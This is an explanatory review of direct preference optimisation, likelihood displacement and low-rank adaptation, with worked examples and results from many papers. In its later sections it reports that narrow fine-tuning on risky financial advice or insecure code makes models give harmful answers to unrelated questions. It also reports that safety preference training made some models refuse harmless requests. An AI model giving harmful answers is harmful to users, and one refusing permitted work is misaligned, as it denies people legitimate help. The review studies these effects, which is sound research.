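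For real models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the strict rule on offsets with a penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Before this training, the model scored 25.4%. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did clearly better when only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter could change, which fits the explanation that it compensates for limited capacity. The experiments have no RLHF baseline, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO but not that it reaches the RLHF solution.

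### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes each preferred response more likely than the rejected one. In terms of the reference policy, the condition is

log( ref(y_w) / ref(y_l) ) > −( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) / β

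The running example violates this condition at β = 1. The base model produces A ten times as often as D, so the log-odds of D against A are −2.30, and D's reward advantage of 2 is too small to reverse them. The RLHF target therefore assigns 24% to A and only 18% to D.

DPO still reaches the same ratio as RLHF. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of people choose D over A, and the loss for that pair is lowest when training raises the log-odds of D by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The log-odds then end at −0.30, as under RLHF. For an unrestricted policy, both methods add the reward gap divided by β to the reference policy's log-odds, whether or not the result is positive. The claim is therefore wrong for noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

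To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues assume that the preferred response wins every comparison. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so it has no finite optimum. But this happens for any pair labelled this way, including pairs that satisfy the condition, and it happens to reward models too. To prove that the condition is sufficient, they assume noisy labels instead, so the two halves of the theorem rest on different assumptions. They acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

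The paper is more convincing about a limitation that both methods share. Each moves the odds towards the preferred response by a set amount, so the rejected response stays more likely if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset failed their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20.

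It is less clear whether this counts as misalignment. These are log-probabilities of whole responses, and a long response nearly always has a lower probability than a short one. A good explanation may have thousands of equally good wordings, each less likely than a curt refusal, even if the model explains far more often than it refuses. For a pair one standard deviation below even odds, the preferred response's odds against the other would have to rise by a factor of about 10²⁰ for it to become the more likely one.

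Yang and colleagues also point out that DPO's gradient weakens before such a pair reaches even odds. The gradient's strength depends on how far the pair has moved from the reference policy, not on which response is now more likely. At β = 0.1, the factor that scales the gradient starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.009 by the time a pair that began at −46.7 reaches even odds. When labels are noisy, this weakening helps training stop in the right place. It is a problem only if the goal is to make the preferred response more likely than the other one.

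To meet that goal, their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from the gap in implicit reward, so the preferred response has to gain more before the loss becomes small. To test it with poor reference policies, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from part of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to users' requests.

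| Share of data used to worsen the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

With the original reference policy and an older judge, the scores were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO. This is reasonable evidence that DPO does worse from a bad starting point and that a margin helps. It does not show that DPO reaches a different result from RLHF, because Yang and colleagues did not train an RLHF model from the same reference policies, and the KL penalty would have kept that model close to them too.

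### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

Experiments comparing DPO with online reinforcement learning rarely test their equivalence, because the two methods usually learn from different responses and often use different penalties. The experiments do show which differences matter in practice.

The most recent paper, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), trained models to turn requests about sound into settings in a fixed format. With a low β, DPO often broke the format on unfamiliar requests, while GRPO always kept to it, even with no KL penalty. GRPO had an advantage because its model received a reward of −1 whenever one of its own responses broke the format. The DPO model learned only from a fixed set of preference pairs, which may not have included the mistakes it later made.

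*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found almost no difference between DPO and online GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. DPO scored 94.2% and GRPO 93.7%, but the model had scored 94.0% before either kind of training, so there was little room to improve. On AIME 2026, GRPO solved six of the 30 problems and DPO four, a difference too small to show which method is better.

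*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs, in which model size affected whether DPO or a version of GRPO scored higher on GSM8K. A Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 34.0% with DPO and 32.5% with GRPO, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 49.1% with DPO and 58.0% with GRPO. GRPO's advantage did not carry over to MATH, a harder benchmark, where all five methods tested scored within 0.54 percentage points of one another. Li ran GRPO without a KL penalty and DPO with β = 0.1, so the two methods had different optima. Li did no online runs on the larger models. None of 19 modified versions of the DPO loss scored significantly higher than the original.

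Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come closest to separating the effect of the loss from the effect of where the responses come from. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses generated in advance, on responses refreshed every few steps, and on responses from the current model at every step. They scored the responses with a reward model and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt for DPO. They also trained with GRPO, which used the same reward model's scores directly.

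| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses generated in advance | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Generating responses during training rather than in advance made much more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The two judges disagreed about which method was better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Results were similar on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. On MATH-500, DPO with responses generated in advance raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while online DPO and GRPO both reached between 58% and 59%. DPO still reached 58.9% when the responses were refreshed only once every 100 steps, so it seems to need responses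 from a fairly recent version of the model, but not from the current one.

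## Why can direct preference optimisation make a preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss for a pair of responses depends on their probabilities only through the ratio between them. Suppose the running example compares only D and A, with β = 1 and labels that reflect the true reward gap of 2. The loss is then lowest when D is about 0.74 times as likely as A, up from 0.10 in the base model. Many policies have this ratio, including the three trained ones below.

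| | A | B | C | D | D/A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Each response has its own logit | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| A and D keep their total of 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| A and D both fall | 0.054 | 0.604 | 0.302 | 0.040 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

In the last row, D has become less likely even though it won most of the comparisons. The probability it lost has gone to B and C, and the data contain no information about either. This is harmless here because B and C are better than A. If they were worthless, the policy in the last row would have an average reward of 0.08, but its DPO loss would be the same.

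Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version. If a policy minimises the loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor and the remaining probability is spread over the other responses in any way.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even as the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same decline on test data.

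### Why similar responses fall together

The loss permits displacement, but the gradient determines whether it happens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the gradient for one pair as

∇ loss = −β × σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) × ( ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward and σ(…) is the factor that weakens the gradient as training separates the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. The last bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal strength.

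If each response had its own logit, D would always gain, as in the second row of the table. In a real model the two pushes act on the same weights. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that one small step changes them in proportion to

preferred: |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

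The product g_w · g_l measures how much a change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Suppose g_w is (1, 0) and g_l is (1.5, 0.5). The product is 1.5, so the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5 units and the rejected one's falls by 1. The gap between them widens, which lowers the loss, even though both responses become less likely.

The preferred response becomes less likely only when the inner product of the two responses' gradients is larger than |g_w|², the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. This requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient. Similar gradients are not enough, because if the two were identical, their effects would cancel and neither response's probability would change.

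The preferred response never loses more log-probability than the rejected one, but it can lose more probability, contrary to another claim by Jian and colleagues. With the gradients above, a preferred response with probability 0.9 would lose nine times as much probability as a rejected one with probability 0.05.

Kim and colleagues offer a simpler rule, in which a response becomes more likely whenever it wins more of its comparisons than the policy predicts. By that rule, D should become more likely at the start of training, since it wins 88% of the time and the policy predicts 50%. But their formula leaves out the cause of displacement, which is the effect of one response's update on another. In their experiments, a single step on a single pair behaved as the rule predicts, except that a response resembling the preferred one also became more likely. A step on a whole dataset made many of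 the preferred responses less likely, which they attribute to correlations in meaning. They recommend putting more good responses in the data and refreshing it with responses from the current model. The loss then covers more of the good responses, but the correlations remain.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

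| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
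| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but training models to prefer "No" to "Never" made some of them answer "Yes". Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity or to training on many examples and tokens, but this experiment shows that it can occur without either.

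The cause is how a model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and takes its dot product with a fixed-length vector for each token to get that token's logit. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors share, and the resulting direction may point away from both.

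For example, suppose each token vector is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives a step of −0.5. Each logit changes by the product of this step and the token's number, which is +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". If "No" started at 80% and the others at 10% each, "No" falls to about 70% and "Never" to 7%, while "Yes" rises to 24%. The policy now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly than before. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training, but Razin and colleagues show that the same products help to determine which tokens gain.

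Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most likely response. They sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The most likely answer, which was in neither group, gained probability. Some of this gain would occur even if the responses shared no features. When a pair loses probability and the other logits stay the same, the probability of every other response rises by the same percentage, so the most likely one gains the most in absolute terms. The preferred answers also gained probability in this test, so it is better evidence of a side effect of DPO than of displacement itself.

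### How safety training reduced refusals

Displacement matters most when it makes dangerous responses more likely. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. They generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and they used a reward model to choose between them.

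DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made both refusals less likely and compliance more likely, just as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had made "Yes" more likely.

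To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response, giving S_w for the preferred response and S_l for the rejected one, and compute

CHES score = S_w · S_l − |S_w|²

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. The score has the same form as the condition on gradients, and a high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring sets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted almost none of this change. Pairs with long rejected responses tend to score high, because the sum S_l then has more terms and nearly all the products are positive.

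Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised refusals more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. But this filtering discards 95% of the data, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that nearly identical pairs may still hold useful information, even if they do not suit a margin-based loss.

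### Unanimous labels and unbounded margins

The example so far has assumed noisy labels. If every label favours D, the best ratio of D to A is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimum then gives A zero probability at any positive β. The KL penalty in DPO's underlying objective therefore no longer affects that pair.

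Small groups of raters often agree unanimously, even though the wider population rarely does. If 80% of people prefer D, three raters will all choose D about half the time, and a single rater can't show any disagreement. RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

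As the margin grows, more of it must also come from making the rejected response less likely. D starts at 5%, so its log-probability can rise by at most log 20, or about 3, before D is certain. A margin of 10 would therefore require A's log-probability to fall by at least 7, making A over a thousand times less likely. If D shares features with A, lowering A's probability that far can lower D's as well.

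Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which sets a target for the margin:

loss = ( log( π(y_w) / ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ has the same role as β. With τ = 0.25, the target margin is 2, and the loss rises again if the margin exceeds it. If only 88% of labels favour D, the best margin falls to about 1.5. IPO comes from an objective that replaces the reward with the probability of beating a randomly drawn response. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty still limits the policy even when all labels favour the same response.

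IPO does not prevent displacement, because its loss also depends only on the ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio near the reference policy's without keeping each response's probability near its old value. The last policy in the first table, with D at 0.040 and A at 0.054, has an IPO loss of almost zero for a single label at τ = 0.25. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO, like DPO, can fit the data perfectly and still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one.

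### Holding the pair's total probability steady

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the normalising constant Z, which cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from another. The policy itself is always normalised, because a language model's probabilities add up to 1, but the loss does not specify how much of that total should go to the two responses in the pair.

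Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

λ × ( log( (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) / (ref(y_w) + ref(y_l)) ) )²

It raises each probability to the power of one over the response's length, so that long responses don't dominate. If we ignore length, a strong penalty would give the third row of the first table, where D rises to 0.23. Holding the total for A and D steady is a useful default, but it isn't always correct, because the RLHF target for the true rewards reduces that total from 0.55 to 0.42.

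Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. They compared N-DPO with DPO plus a supervised fine-tuning term, and with DPOP, another variant that raises the likelihood of preferred responses. Win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, and the other columns show the change in average score across seven knowledge and reasoning tests.

| | Win rate, Mistral-7B | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, OLMo-7B | Tests, Mistral | Tests, Llama | Tests, OLMo |
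|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 | | | |
| DPO | 23.66 | 21.72 | 8.96 | −2.80 | −3.25 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | 24.97 | 9.88 | −0.98 | +3.04 | +0.72 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 20.11 | 4.12 | 2.69 | +3.88 | +0.53 | −4.89 |
| DPOP | 18.22 | 15.92 | 4.42 | +0.81 | +1.38 | +1.28 |

N-DPO had the highest win rate on every model. The fine-tuning term made Llama far worse than before training, perhaps because the preferred responses in UltraFeedback are worse than what Llama already wrote. Raising a preferred response's likelihood helps only if the response is worth copying. The same penalty gave mixed results with SimPO, which has no reference policy. Llama's win rate fell from 26.74 to 25.54 while its test scores improved, whereas OLMo's win rate rose and its test scores fell.

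### Combining preferences with other anchors

Jian and colleagues' remedy, Stable Preference Optimisation (SPO), continues supervised fine-tuning during preference training. It is a bilevel method, with one optimisation problem nested inside another. The inner problem fits the model's main weights to demonstrations, and the outer one trains a low-rank adapter on preferences. SPO also adds a penalty when the rejected response has a larger gradient than the preferred one, the condition that makes it possible for the preferred response to become less likely.

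| Accuracy on GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then SPO | 49.3 | 54.4 |

DPO erased all of Qwen's gains from fine-tuning. SPO did better than fine-tuning alone, though some of its advantage may come from the extra training on demonstrations.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) design the gradient directly for safety training, rather than deriving it from that objective. Their method, also called Suan, weights each pair by how likely the two responses currently are, not by how far they have moved from the reference policy. The weight is 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely,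 and it falls to 0.02 once the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the other. A second term pulls each response's probability separately towards its reference value, which penalises lowering both together.

In tests across eight model families, models trained on safety preferences with DPO or SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, resisted harmful requests well but refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. IPO preserved quality but improved safety little. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals. In a test on Gemma-2, the likelihood of preferred responses dropped sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan. With β = 0.01, DPO's output on Llama-3.1 deteriorated so badly that its safety score was meaningless.

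DPO therefore made models refuse too much in these experiments and too little in Razin and colleagues', probably because the data differed. Cherednichenko and Klypa paired safe responses with unsafe ones, whereas most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals.

### How can the text improve while preferred responses become less likely?

DPO often produces better text even as the likelihood of the preferred responses falls, partly because "preferred" means only better than one alternative. In the running example, B beats A, but the RLHF target at β = 0.25 reduces B from 30% to 9% because D is better still, so even a perfect optimiser would make B less likely.

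Im and colleagues found that a large fall in the probability of a single token can also make a preferred answer less likely. DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens in Llama's responses by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10. A fall of 10 in one token's log-probability makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token is unaffected. When the model writes its own text, it can choose a different token at that point and continue much as before. N-DPO mostly reduced these extreme falls and had little effect on the other tokens.

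*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) treats displacement as part of learning. Preferred responses often lie close to the reference policy's peaks. The paper argues that if people judge by many criteria at once, learning their preferences moves probability away from those peaks and spreads it over a wider range of good responses. It hypothesises that the preferences behind general instruction-following are of this kind.

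*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely and probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about. It also reports that the likelihood of already unlikely responses falls disproportionately. Spreading and concentration can produce the same drop in the preferred responses' likelihood, so telling them apart requires sampling from the trained model and examining its outputs.

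## What does low-rank adaptation constrain?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how training can change a model's weights. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, the model uses

W' = W + (α/r) × BA

Training leaves W frozen and changes only A and B. If W is an m by n matrix, A is r by n and B is m by r. The rank r is usually small, and the constant α scales the adapter. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million values, while training a rank-8 adapter changes only 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536. Training fewer values takes less memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), reports that LoRA cut the memory requirement for GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

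A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially produces the same outputs as the original.

Li and colleagues describe LoRA as minimising any chosen loss while keeping the change to each matrix at rank r or lower. The loss alone still determines which outputs training favours.

### What one direction can do

At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input vector h, the adapter adds b × (a · h) to the matrix's output, leaving aside the constant α. The number a · h determines how much of b the adapter adds.

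Suppose a rank-one adapter acts directly on the logits of the four responses in the running example. If a · h is 1 for the example prompt and b is (0, 1, 1, 2), the policy becomes 24% A, 39% B, 19% C and 18% D, which is the RLHF target at β = 1. Since b can be any four numbers, a rank-one adapter in this position can reach any distribution that gives every response some probability.

The restriction appears when several prompts share the adapter. A prompt for which a · h is 0.5 gets the same logit changes at half strength, and one for which it is −1 gets them with the signs reversed. If B's logit must rise by 2 for another prompt while the other logits stay the same, no multiple of (0, 1, 1, 2) can produce that change, and the adapter needs another direction. Real adapters are usually applied to matrices inside the network, where later layers transform what they add, so their effects on the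 outputs are harder to predict.

### Low rank does not limit the size of the change

Multiplying b by 10 leaves the rank at one but gives D 99.96% of the probability. KL(policy ‖ base) is then 2.99, almost the same as for a policy that always answers D. KL(base ‖ policy) is 11.5 and grows without limit as b grows. Low rank therefore puts no bound on the KL divergence in either order.

The size of the change depends on α, the learning rate and the length of training. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that dividing by r makes the size depend mainly on α and much less on the rank. Thinking Machines found that learning curves at different ranks were very similar early in training. This happens because BA is a sum of r rank-one terms with the same expected first update, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average.

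### Rank-one adapters that cause broad misbehaviour

Even a rank-one adapter can produce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. One version used a single rank-one adapter with α = 256, and another used rank-32 adapters on all the matrices they targeted, with α = 64. The multiplier α/r was therefore 256 for the single adapter and 2 for the others. In both versions, the model began to give harmful answers to eight harmless questions.

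The effect depended on superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model's behavior and protect it against further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could make the model misbehave again.

Misbehaviour can even be broader at a lower rank. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to code.

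| Rank | Coherent but misaligned answers | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned answers only about 0.3% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too few directions for a specialised solution to writing insecure code, so training strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. With more directions, the model could learn the narrow task separately.

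The evidence for an effect of rank itself is limited. The table comes from one run at each rank, and the pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. Every rank-64 adapter also reached a lower training loss than every rank-one adapter, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to how far training went, not to rank alone. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent broad misbehaviour either. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

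One direction may be enough because the relevant behaviour is already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. An adapter that could not store the whole behaviour itself can still have a large effect by amplifying such directions.

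### When supervised fine-tuning runs out of capacity

An adapter's rank matters more when the training data contain a lot to learn. Thinking Machines compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate for each. In supervised fine-tuning, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at about the same rate. When low-rank adapters fell behind, their loss fell more slowly but did not level off at a fixed floor.

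A lower-rank update can match the loss of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues cite Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that full fine-tuning produces updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapter updates. Much of that extra rank is apparently unnecessary for post-training datasets of ordinary size.

In training on 10,000 reasoning examples, large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and the gap was about the same at every rank. Thinking Machines suspect that the product BA is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can often avoid the problem by using them.

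The choice of which layers to adapt also matters. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention layers. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the MLPs worked much better, and that adding attention adapters gave no further benefit. The number of trainable values does not explain the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, MLP adapters of rank 128 outperformed attention adapters of rank 256, although each set had about a quarter of a billion values.

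Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning also requires a separate learning rate for each. Across 14 models, the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the ratio was closer to 15, because the adapter's B matrix starts at zero and the adapter takes time to reach full effect. Using the same rate for both methods can therefore make LoRA seem to learn less and change the model less.

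### How many bits does a reward carry?

Thinking Machines found that rank-one adapters were enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and MATH with a policy gradient and a reward for correct answers. They avoided Qwen models for these runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base on a harder dataset, adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning, and both methods led the model to write longer reasoning with backtracking.

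They explain this by comparing the information in the rewards with the adapter's capacity. A correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so its 320,000 rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, nearly ten times the number of rewards. Earlier work estimated that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, which would let the adapter store about 6 million bits.

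Supervised fine-tuning can require an adapter to store far more information. Each token of a demonstration carries about one bit for a typical language model, so 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each contain about 10 million bits. At two bits per parameter, a rank-one adapter couldn't memorise all of that information, but this might not be necessary, since much of it concerns incidental wording.

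The 320,000 bits are an upper limit. A reward carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely beforehand. In the running example, a check that fails A and passes the others gives one bit per response at the start. Once A's probability falls to 2%, the check gives only about 0.14 bits per response. If the model always fails a problem, the reward carries no information, and the model learns nothing from it.

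Enough storage also doesn't guarantee a good solution. An adapter with room for 6 million bits might still be unable to express any weight change that solves the task. The count explains why a small adapter need not run out of space, but it takes experiments to show that the adapter can represent a useful policy. The estimate also applies to policy gradients that use one reward per response, and other reinforcement learning methods could learn more from each response.

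### Training with thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few trainable values reinforcement learning needs. Even at rank one, ordinary LoRA needs millions of values for a large model, because a and b are as long as the sides of each matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into rank-one parts ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest parts, usually two. The P matrices are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. These numbers control how the model recombines some of W's strongest existing directions.

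Morris and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K before further training. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the score to 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

Another table in the same paper lists the 7-billion-parameter model at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and the 3-billion-parameter model at 76.0%. If 88.2% is the right baseline, training 13 parameters added about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The larger gains on harder tests are therefore better evidence for TinyLoRA. The table below shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on difficult mathematics problems.

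| Trainable values | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training just thirteen values produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full training. But Morris and colleagues took the results for the untrained and fully trained models from another paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap.

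Twenty-six bytes are very unlikely to contain a new method of solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable values and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance. The result shows how small an update may be needed to bring out an existing ability, but not how large an update is needed to teach a new one.

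The paper calls reinforcement learning updates more "information-dense" than supervised ones, but also argues that reinforcement learning provides less information. Both claims can hold if "dense" means that a larger share of the information is useful. Many of a demonstration's bits concern incidental wording, while a reward has at most one bit, which concerns only whether the answer was right. A small adapter trained on demonstrations may therefore use up its capacity on wording.

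The GSM8K run also shows that the count of reward bits can far exceed the information that training retains. The run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four responses per problem, which gives up to 90,000 bits of reward. The thirteen 16-bit numbers it trained can store only 208 bits, so training succeeded while retaining less than 1% of that maximum.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is confounded because the supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the reward and how much from the source of the solutions.

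### How reinforcement learning uses an adapter's directions

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions, even when many are available. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models and tracked the adapters' effective rank. This measure is highest when all directions have equal strength. For two directions, it is 2 if each accounts for half of the squared strength and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90%.

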